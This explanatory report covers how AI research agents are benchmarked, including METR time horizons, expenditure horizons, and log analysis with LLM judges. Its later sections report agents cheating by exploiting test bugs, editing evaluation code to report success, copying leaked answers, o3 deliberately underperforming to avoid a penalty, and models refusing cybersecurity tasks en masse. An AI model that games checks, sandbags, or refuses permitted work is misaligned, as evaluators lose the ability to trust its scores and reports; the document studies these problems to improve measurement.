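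The 2024 ranking is out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which converts METR's published run data into passes and failures, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of 97%, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 4.5, released a few months earlier. Passing RE-Bench was therefore already routine for a leading model from early 2026, and several stronger models have come out since. These pass rates, unlike normalised scores, don't show how far Opus 4.6 would beat an expert.

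Recruiting experts is expensive, so many builders use results that people have already produced. In MLE-bench, an agent earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its submission would have placed high enough in the original competition. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) used seven research competitions and measured how much of the gap between a baseline and the top human entrant each agent closed. The best agent closed 9.3%. The winner of a competition is a demanding standard, because a typical expert would not do as well.

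Old results can also make a baseline too easy to beat. In the language-model task from Vals AI, the reference is a 2019 model that needs 0.85 bits to encode each byte of unseen text, where a lower number means better prediction. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 0.8232. Its training run took 30 minutes on one H100, compared with 175 hours on an older type of chip for the reference. Part of the agents' lead reflects seven years of human research, because the leading agents used techniques that people invented after 2019, such as rotary position embeddings.

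The index's other reference points also vary, and include an established compression program, the agreement between two human annotators, and the score of another company's model. An agent that scores 0.5 has therefore matched the reference, but not necessarily a person.

### Held-out data

An agent that can check its score repeatedly will eventually benefit from luck. If it tries 100 equally good solutions and each measurement has a random error of about two points, the best measurement will be about five points too high on average. If the evaluator uses the same data for the final score, that score will include this error.

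Benchmark builders give the agent development data and keep separate test data hidden so that they can detect overfitting. Bespoke Labs designed AutoResearchExam, a benchmark of open-ended machine-learning problems, to distinguish real progress on the test data from overfitting to the development data. If the development score keeps rising while the hidden test score stays flat, the agent is overfitting.

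In one Vals AI task, agents improve the scaffold around a weaker model so that the model judges web apps more like a human would. Agents could see only the model's overall agreement with human graders on 12 apps, and the evaluators tested the result on 24 hidden apps. GPT-6 Astra chose a design that looked better during development but reached only 67.8% agreement on the hidden apps, ten points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

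Another agent, Qwen 3.8 Max, noticed that identical scaffolds could get different development scores, so it began submitting unchanged copies alongside its new versions to measure how much of each difference was noise. Its final scaffold's score still varied between 70.7% and 74.6% over three complete tests on the hidden apps.

Hidden tests can also be too small. This one has 205 graded steps. If the steps were independent, a score near 80% would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. The true error is probably larger, because steps from the same app are probably correlated. Nine agents scored within four points of the leader, so their order is weak evidence of which is better.

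The startup Synthetic Sciences released the FrontierML benchmark in November 2026. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), agents have 12 hours to work on an open problem without direct access to the test data or the criteria for judging the result, so they have to design their own measure of progress and decide how far to trust it. This brings the benchmark closer to open-ended research, although its builders still choose the problem and the final criteria.

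### What different designs can measure

No single benchmark covers all of these abilities. The main designs isolate different parts of research and compare agents against different standards.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard for comparison | What it makes measurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 engineering problems | Expert solutions, and people with up to 8 hours | How agents and people compare with equal time |
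| MLE-bench | 75 Kaggle competitions | Medal thresholds from human entrants | Applied machine learning on many kinds of data |
| EXP-Bench | 461 experiments from 51 papers | The published experiment | Which stage of an experiment goes wrong |
| PostTrainBench | 28 pairs of base model and test | Developers' official models | Whether an agent can manage a training project alone |
| MLS-Bench | 140 research questions | The best reproducible human methods | Whether a method works across settings and scales |
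| Vals RSI Index | 4 stages of model development | A mix of published, human and model results | Strengths and weaknesses across model development |
| FrontierML | 25 open problems | Hidden criteria | Whether an agent can judge its own progress |

Recent scores on PostTrainBench are much higher than those from March. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, includes results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5%, compared with 4.5% for the untrained model and 44.8% for the official version, which gives a normalised score of 0.79. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.65. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.36, which covers all four base models, but agents appear to have closed much of the gap.

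There are still large differences behind the average. On function calling, GPT-5.6 Sol's model scored 93.5%, above the official model's 84%, while the models from Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5 scored zero. Some of this could be due to luck, since GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on function calling in the March tests, with a standard deviation of 40.8 points between runs.

On the Vals AI index, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest average, about 0.38, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. It beats the reference in language-model training and roughly matches it in compression, where the goal is to shrink 100 megabytes of Wikipedia as far as possible. All agents score well below the references in improving a scaffold and in post-training. The results come from one run per task, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

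The scale also affects how large the remaining gap looks. Claude Fable 5.2 raised agreement with human graders from 50% to 78.7%, and the human reference is 93.6%. By the RE-Bench formula, it covered 66% of the distance from the starting score to the reference. The Vals AI index uses a logarithmic scale, on which removing the last few errors counts for more. It gives the model 0.19 and the reference 0.5, which puts the model 38% of the way there.

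Post-training was the hardest task for most agents. They had 30 hours and sixteen GPUs to improve a model that answered 35.4% of a set of financial questions correctly. Of 27 agents, 18 submitted a worse model than the one they received. The index gives all 18 a zero, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that lost one point from one that broke the model almost completely. Gemini 3.8 Flash submitted a model that scored only 3.5%. It had chosen that model mainly because the model completed simulated tool calls, which was poor evidence that it could answer the questions.

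The same task shows why a benchmark builder should read the submissions. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two candidate models, found that neither gave better answers, and submitted the original model with new instructions about finance. The score rose to 40.0%. Rejecting the failed models was good research judgment, but the improvement came from a prompt, so the higher score is poor evidence that the agent can post-train a model.

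Claude Fable 5.2 also leads FrontierML, with an average of 0.523. The leading agents can make progress on unfamiliar problems without seeing a score, but according to Radar Digital, none of the five models tested reached the "high-performance" level set by the benchmark's builders on any of the 25 problems.

### Recurring faults

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer rank the leading agents. It is close to saturation when the gaps between new models are smaller than the differences between repeated runs of one model. RE-Bench is saturated as a pass-or-fail test, but its normalised scores may continue to rank agents for longer, because an agent can score higher than the reference solution.

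Builders can also raise the standard. Mini-Frontier-Lab, a benchmark from Meta's FAIR research group and four universities, has 29 tasks from the work of a language-model laboratory. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* that the best agent met the expert standard on 3.4% of its attempts. This is far below the 97% on RE-Bench, but the tasks and pass marks differ too much to tell how much harder the work is.

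When a benchmark reuses competitions or papers, agents may already know the published solutions or find them online. Warning signs include much better results on old tasks than on new ones, and logs in which the agent follows a known winning solution without testing alternatives. *MLE-bench* checks submissions for plagiarism, and *ResearchGym* (2026) criticises several earlier benchmarks for using older tasks whose solutions are probably in the models' training data. Lyu and colleagues turned off web search in their main experiments. They also used the strongest known method they could reproduce as a baseline, so an agent gains little by merely recalling that method.

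Practice on similar tasks can also inflate scores on PostTrainBench. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates many post-training tasks and collects logs that models can learn from. It also lists several scaffolds that raise scores on the benchmark by organising the agent's search for data or its training workflow. Both approaches may well produce better research agents, but if scores rise on PostTrainBench and not on other research tasks, practice on this kind of task is the likelier explanation.

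Some metrics reward careful tuning more than new ideas. Vals AI found that the best submissions mainly combined and adjusted known techniques. In the post-training task, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 all generated examples with a stronger model and trained on them, and none tried reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues also found that agents were better at tuning than at inventing methods, even with more attempts and computing time. Experts who read the agents' work rarely found a new mechanism.

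A benchmark that rewards tuning can be useful, because tuning is a large part of real AI development. It is flawed only if its builder claims that it measures invention. The builder can check whether an agent has done more than tune by testing the submitted method on another dataset or a larger model, as MLS-Bench does, and by asking experts whether the idea is new.

Agents often stop before their time runs out. Vals AI restarts each agent until the time budget ends and has it record its experiments in a notebook, so that the next attempt can continue from where the last one stopped. Kimi K3 sometimes treated a project as finished, then found improvements after the scaffold restarted it.

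Restarting agents in this way gives a better estimate of what they can achieve with the full budget. It also stops them from deciding when to finish, which is part of research. Benchmark builders who want to measure that decision should leave it to the agent and report the unused time alongside the score.

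## Expressing benchmark results as human working time or cost

A score of 0.5 on RE-Bench represents a different amount of progress from 0.5 on the Vals AI index, because each benchmark has its own reference solutions. METR's time horizon puts very different tasks on one scale, the time skilled people need to complete them. METR has also proposed a scale in dollars for problems whose solutions can always be improved slightly.

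### How to compute a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a set of 170 tasks. The shortest are single decisions, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to speed up a trading-strategy testing program 30-fold by using a GPU. The set includes the seven RE-Bench problems, and most of the other long tasks come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

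Skilled professionals made timed attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), whereas the ordinary average would be five. When nobody has successfully completed a task, METR's researchers estimate its length.

Each agent then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR sets a pass mark for tasks with a continuous score. If an agent passes by cheating and the evaluators don't catch it, that pass raises the horizon. The calculation does not use the agent's own working time.

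The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's success rate p from the task's length t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Each agent has its own fitted values of h and β. When a task's length equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the agent's time horizon. The slope β is the amount by which the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), fall each time task length doubles. The curve uses the logarithm of time because the tasks range from one second to around 30 hours, and on a linear scale the short ones would crowd together at one end.

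In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) describes how the program finds the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It maximises the sum, over all tasks, of

w × [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

where S is the share of attempts that passed. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so four versions of a crossword task together count as two tasks. To get a margin of error, METR repeats the fit on many random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

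Rearranging the formula for p gives the task length for any other success rate:

length = h / 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 27 hours and a slope of 0.6. For 80% success, ln(0.8 / 0.2) is 1.39, and dividing this by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The 80% horizon is therefore 27 / 2^2.31, or about 5.4 hours.

| Success rate | Task length in human time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 8 minutes |
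| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 20% | 134 hours |

The slope is an assumption, but it fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 10.3 hours. The 99% figure is only an extrapolation. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

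By the same formula, this agent would fail about 35% of tasks that take a person 13.5 hours, so its 27-hour horizon does not mean that people can hand over every shorter task. That failure rate may be acceptable when checking the result is quick, but some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

### METR's November 2026 update

In the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Models soon approached the limit of what the tasks could measure. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but models soon approached the limit of the expanded set too. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon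 of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The November update added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that these horizons double about every 3.6 months, which implies roughly tenfold growth in a year (2^(12/3.6)), compared with a little over threefold if the doubling time were seven months.

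*METR Time Horizons* had described growth of about tenfold a year after the January expansion. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. The November doubling time shows no sign of a slowdown, although a rate fitted over many months would take time to reflect one.

A rough check gives a similar rate. The increase from 50 minutes in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is about five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months. But the estimates for individual models are much weaker evidence than the trend. The 27-hour estimate is well inside the interval for Opus 4.6, so those two results alone would not show that models had improved since the start of the year.

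The update also covers work that requires more judgment. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. However, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

That result and the models' failure to design a useful evaluation, mentioned earlier, are both hard to convert into hours. A time horizon requires a pass mark, and if every design falls below it, the pass rate stays at zero even if the designs are getting better. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, which can be true even if none of the designs was good enough to use. Sayash Kapoor, who led the work on open-world evaluations, welcomed the more creative tasks and said that a fuller understanding would need much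 more work.

### Wide margins and missing human timings

The margin of error is widest for the best models, because few tasks are hard enough to show where they start to fail. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the January note, a lead author of the original paper said they had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

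The shape of the curve adds to the uncertainty. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. The curve can fit those failures only with a shallower slope, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR counted every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a pass, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

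The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that an expert estimated 29% of the lengths in the 228-task set because valid human timings were missing.

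These errors probably make the highest horizons too long, because METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest listed times. One attempt to correct for this lowered the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any correction between zero and 60%.

METR's treatment of failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If someone works on a task for ten hours and fails, that suggests the task takes longer than ten hours, but METR averages only the successful times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking the failures into account raised horizons by 28–47%. METR left the failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

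The doubling time is much less sensitive to these choices, and in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis it never changed by more than 10%. For example, if all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same.

An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the estimated doubling time. Suppose measured horizons rise from 1 hour to 32 hours in 20 months, which is five doublings at four months each. If the time for the one-hour task is correct but the time for the 32-hour task is double the true figure, horizons actually rose to 16 hours, which is four doublings at five months each. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks lack human timings, so METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

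More human timings would help, but they are expensive. Having two people complete each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the original HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. At a similar failure rate and $150 an hour, the work could cost close to $1 million. The existing, incomplete set of human timings took several researcher-years of effort, according to a reply in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*.

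### How closely the tasks resemble real work

A few tasks can greatly affect a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original task set had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore raise a model's horizon by training it on such contests. Later expansions of the task set make this harder but don't prevent it.

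When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed its high scores on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the model is good at optimisation. That would make the scores legitimate, but a horizon that depends so heavily on a few optimisation problems is a poor guide to other kinds of work.

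To test whether tidy tasks were distorting the results, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources and an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This is stronger evidence for the trend than for any particular horizon. It also covers only tasks that a program can score, so it provides little evidence about research where people disagree over what counts as success.

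Time horizons vary between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen.

A time horizon also depends on whose working time METR measures. On a small set of METR's own software repairs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's tasks are meant for people with relevant skills but no prior knowledge of the project, so a horizon is closer to contractor time. If the same ratios applied to a 27-hour task, someone who knew the code well would finish it in 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

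This difference may explain part of the gap that Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found between METR's trend and work inside AI companies. Naam extrapolated 80% horizons from models' scores on a broader capability index, and the results were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons, and company researchers usually know their own code, but a gap this large is still a good reason not to read a horizon as the length of research project that an agent can take over. METR's study of Anthropic addresses the effect on real research more directly.

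### Whether each doubling is an equal step

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability can support a claim about how fast capability is growing. Such a claim needs a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature. Without such a scale, a higher score may show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

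Nguyen and Fithian found evidence for this in METR's data. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

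The time horizon is still meaningful because hours of human work have equal units, so it makes sense to say that agents can now do tasks ten times longer than a year ago. But this does not mean that they are ten times more capable or can automate ten times as much work. METR's January note similarly argues that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures may be harder for people to fix.

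The problem grows when forecasters extend the trend to projects that take months. METR's tasks are self-contained, while people usually do work of that length with colleagues and regular feedback. It is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI can do the whole project alone or that it can do it with the usual help from a manager. Forecasts also depend on whether each doubling becomes easier or harder than the last. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing this assumption alone can move the arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

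### The expenditure horizon

A pass-or-fail result discards information when a task has a continuous score, and it doesn't determine how much money or computing power an agent should get. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon for problems where the goal is to improve a number. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than the person on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

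METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR first estimated the labour cost of further human progress. Two leading contributors said that six of their improvements took about 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total. METR combined this with estimates from an LLM judge and settled on about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

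Six models then worked on the March 2026 version of the program, which trained in about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments. METR retested the solutions many times, because small differences in training time are often noise. If an agent has made training g(B)% faster after spending B dollars, its expenditure horizon is the budget where

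g(B) = B / 2,500

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress during their runs, but retesting confirmed none of it, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, which corresponds to an improvement of about 1.3% (3,300 / 2,500).

The result depends heavily on the estimate of human costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
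|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest cost, the two models' ranking even reverses. An expenditure horizon is therefore hard to interpret without the full curve of progress against spending. The curve shows how much the agent improved the program, which doesn't depend on what people would have charged.

METR's human estimate leaves out computing costs, while experiments made up about 70–90% of most agents' spending. This makes agents look less efficient, but METR thinks cheaper experiments would not change the horizons much. The agents made most of their progress early and then levelled off, so cheaper experiments would mainly help them reach the same plateau sooner.

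The plateau also explains why a company can't expect twice the gain from running an agent twice. METR compares this to picking apples, where an agent that can reach only the low branches will find little left on a second visit. The logs are consistent with this, as GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the program, mostly with small changes to the same few settings.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the main changes by the two best models and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to accept. The accepted ideas accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but rejected changes that worked only because they closely fitted the contest's target. A verifier would have counted those rejected changes as progress too.

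These gains are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates went into the contest. They may understate what agents can do, since the starting program already included improvements that AI had found. They could also overstate it if the models were trained on this contest, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether theirs were.

The measure also covers only agents working alone, though a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. It works only if people eventually overtake the agent. If agents gave better returns at every budget, the two curves would never cross, and METR would instead report how much an agent spends per 1% improvement.

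## Reading agent logs and correcting scores with them

When METR calculates an agent's time horizon, it has to decide how to count passes that the agent got by cheating. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, to get a better result. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to count these passes changed the time horizon more than 20-fold. METR detected a higher rate of cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

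| How METR treats detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that the agent could not have done those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that it could have done them all. Excluding the runs would be fair if the agent cheated at random, but doing so left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that most affect a high horizon estimate. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals more than 16 months of progress at the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the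 model was not far ahead of competing models.

Kirgis and colleagues argue in their paper on log analysis that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. They are answering the view that the highest figure should stand because only outcomes matter and an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen route has still shown ability. Finding a hidden answer is a real skill that security teams should know about, but it works only where somebody has left an answer to find. It is therefore poor evidence that the agent could finish a 270-hour software project.

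Outcome scores can also hide harm. A web benchmark gives a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only by reading the logs.

### How scores go wrong

Cheating is one of several threats to internal validity. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples of these threats that evaluators had found in logs, including some that made agents look worse than they were.

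| Threat | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the answer | Too high | Agents found a published copy of the benchmark and copied from it |
| Shortcuts | Too high | Agents returned a fixed, plausible value instead of computing one |
| Interference with scoring | Too high | Agents changed evaluation code so that it reported success |
| Broken or missing tools | Too low | Installing missing software packages raised scores on a cybersecurity test by 10% |
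| Grading errors | Too low | A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on HCAST by 16% |
| Refusals | Too low | A model declined the task, and the benchmark recorded a failure |
| Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance | Too low | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer science questions wrongly to avoid a penalty |

Several of these problems turned up in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs, described earlier. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three of its benchmarks. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the correct answers in a copy of the dataset or in a paper. On all three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle outside their control, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

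The most serious fault was in a scaffold for τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test. The scaffold, from the benchmark's official repository, showed the model worked examples before each task. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on runs before the log search revealed that the examples included tasks from the test itself. They threw out every result from that scaffold. The scores alone would not have exposed the leak, because an agent can score high either by solving the tasks or by having seen the answers.

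### From a question to a rubric

Kirgis and colleagues give four principles for reading logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the work into smaller steps. The two guides complement each other well.

| Principle | Steps |
|---|---|
| Decide which claim the reading is to test | 1. Define the purpose |
| Check that the logs contain what the question needs | 2. Prepare a database of logs |
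| Get reliable labels and validate them against people | 3. Explore the logs; 4. Refine the question; 5. Develop a scanner; 6. Validate it |
| Relate the labels to outcomes | 7. Use the results |

A scanner is any program that searches logs for a pattern, from a keyword search to an LLM judge. Two common tools for building one are Docent, from the research lab Transluce, and Inspect Scout, an open-source library that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed with Meridian Labs.

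The errors that matter most in a log scanner depend on its purpose. An evaluator looking for rare, dangerous acts, such as an agent deleting a database, can tolerate false alarms because a person can check each one, so the scanner should miss as little as possible. An evaluator estimating how often agents cheat has to worry about both false alarms and misses.

The same logs can also be used to measure specific behaviours. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 τ-Bench tasks in which a simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules, and measured how often the agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

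#### Checking that the log is complete

A complete log includes everything the agent received, every step it took, and how the evaluator graded the result. Instructions are easy to miss because they come from several places. AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, while the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents then explained in the answer field why they were abstaining, which lowered their scores. A reader who saw only the benchmark's instructions would blame the agents rather than the conflicting instructions.

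The log should also record software versions and errors from the model's provider. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher on CORE-Bench with one version of the Codex scaffold than with a later one. With the later version, the agent ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much output. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when a provider temporarily blocks an agent for making too many requests, some scaffolds fail without reporting an error and the benchmark records a wrong answer.

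Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs before the analysis. This is reasonable if the server crashed, but not if the agent caused the crash, so evaluators should report how many runs they removed and why.

#### Reading a sample

Someone has to read some logs before building a scanner. A random sample shows what is typical, but certain runs deserve extra attention. Very short successful runs may involve a shortcut, while runs that stop at a time or token limit may point to a badly designed task. Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading the logs when an agent solves a hard task but fails an easier one, or when repeated runs of the same task give different results.

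Simple counts can help readers decide which logs to examine. UK AISI had 6,390 logs from nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. A plot of log lengths showed that about 30% of one model's logs were roughly 800 messages long. In those logs, 95% of the model's messages were versions of the same refusal, which it usually entered in the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The benchmark had counted all these refusals as failures, so the model's score was weak evidence of what it could do.

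A keyword search confirmed those refusals because the wording hardly varied. Keyword searches worked less well for Dubois and colleagues, who were investigating unexpectedly low scores on another cybersecurity test. They searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but some models refused in other words or abandoned the task without comment. Finding those cases required a judge that could interpret the meaning of the logs.

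#### Writing the rubric

A rubric is a written procedure for deciding which label a log gets. It usually starts as a vague question, such as why the agent failed, and becomes narrower as the evaluator reads. Dubois and colleagues ended up with four labels:

- no refusal, where the agent honestly tries to solve the task;
- partial refusal, where it objects but still makes meaningful progress;
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so;
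- critical refusal, where it keeps refusing and never tries.

To make these distinctions, the judge had to read each log to the end. If it had stopped at the first refusal, it would have mislabelled agents that later did the work.

The rubric for faulty τ-Bench tasks is stricter. The judge considers only failed runs, and it labels a task faulty only if it finds that the agent followed the airline's policy, that the agent did what the customer wanted, and that a fault in the task best explains the failure. It must cite evidence from the log.

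Requiring a citation helps because judges sometimes report things that never happened. Dubois and colleagues also advise asking for the explanation before the label, splitting up long logs, and giving the judge information the agent didn't have, such as the intended solution. In early tests, their judge sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading it, so they changed the prompt to make the judge's role clear.

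### Checking the judge against people

The judge's labels are only useful if its error rates are known. To measure them, the evaluator should have people label a set of logs without seeing the judge's answers, then compare their labels with the judge's. These logs should not be the ones used to improve the rubric, because the rubric may be tuned to those few cases and the evaluator may overestimate how well it works on others.

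Dubois and colleagues validated their refusal judge on 400 samples. It got 99.0% of the four-way labels right, and its F1 score for distinguishing refusals from non-refusals was 0.998. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real refusals, with recall, the share of real refusals that the judge flags. After reviewing these results, the team refined the definition of indirect refusal and tested the new version on the same logs. Those logs were no longer held out, so a fresh set would have given better evidence about the final rubric.

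Deciding whether a task is faulty is much harder. Kirgis and colleagues labelled all 50 τ-Bench Airline tasks by hand and found 25 faulty ones. They compared their labels with those of two LLM judges and with an earlier manual review by Amazon AGI.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Flags that matched the manual labels | Share of the 25 faulty tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AGI (people) | 24 | 20 | 80% |
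| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 96% |

Both judges found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. An evaluator who trusted GPT-5 would have thrown out 12 good tasks. The manual labels are also uncertain, since the two human teams disagreed on 9 of the 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues also did their manual checks after seeing a first set of automated labels, which may have increased the agreement.

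These errors are the basis of a common objection to LLM judges, that if evaluators can't trust a score without reading the logs, they shouldn't trust a model's reading of the logs either. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one described behaviour is much easier than carrying out a long task. Judging also takes less compute than it might seem, because a judge reads each log only a few times, while the agent processes its growing context at every step.

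This is convincing for refusals, where people can check the judge quickly and it rarely errs. It is less convincing for questions experts disagree on, such as whether a research decision was sensible. But even an unreliable judge can help if people have measured its errors.

A judge's errors may differ between agents. Judges can rate longer outputs more highly, or outputs from themselves and similar models. If a judge misses more cheating by one company's agents than by another's, correcting scores with it can distort the ranking. Evaluators should validate the judge on logs from each agent they compare, and do so again whenever they change the judge's model.

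### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Suppose an agent passes 600 of 1,000 runs, for a raw score of 60%, and a judge flags 60 of the passes as cheating. In validation, the judge had a sensitivity (recall) of 0.80, meaning it flagged 80% of the runs that cheated, and a specificity of 0.95, meaning it cleared 95% of the honest runs and flagged the other 5%.

If the true rate of cheating among the passes is r, the judge will flag a share f of them:

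f = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. The estimate implies the following numbers of runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Honest | 28 | 532 | 560 |
| Total | 60 | 540 | 600 |

Of the 60 flags, 32 (53%) are correct. The judge wrongly flags only a small share of honest runs, but there are so many honest runs that false flags are nearly as common as correct ones. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the corrected score is 560 / 1,000, or 56%. Trusting every flag would give 54%. Excluding the 40 runs with cheating, rather than counting them as failures, would give 560 / 960, or 58%.

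The result depends heavily on specificity when cheating is rare:

| Specificity | Estimated cheating among passes | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 60% |
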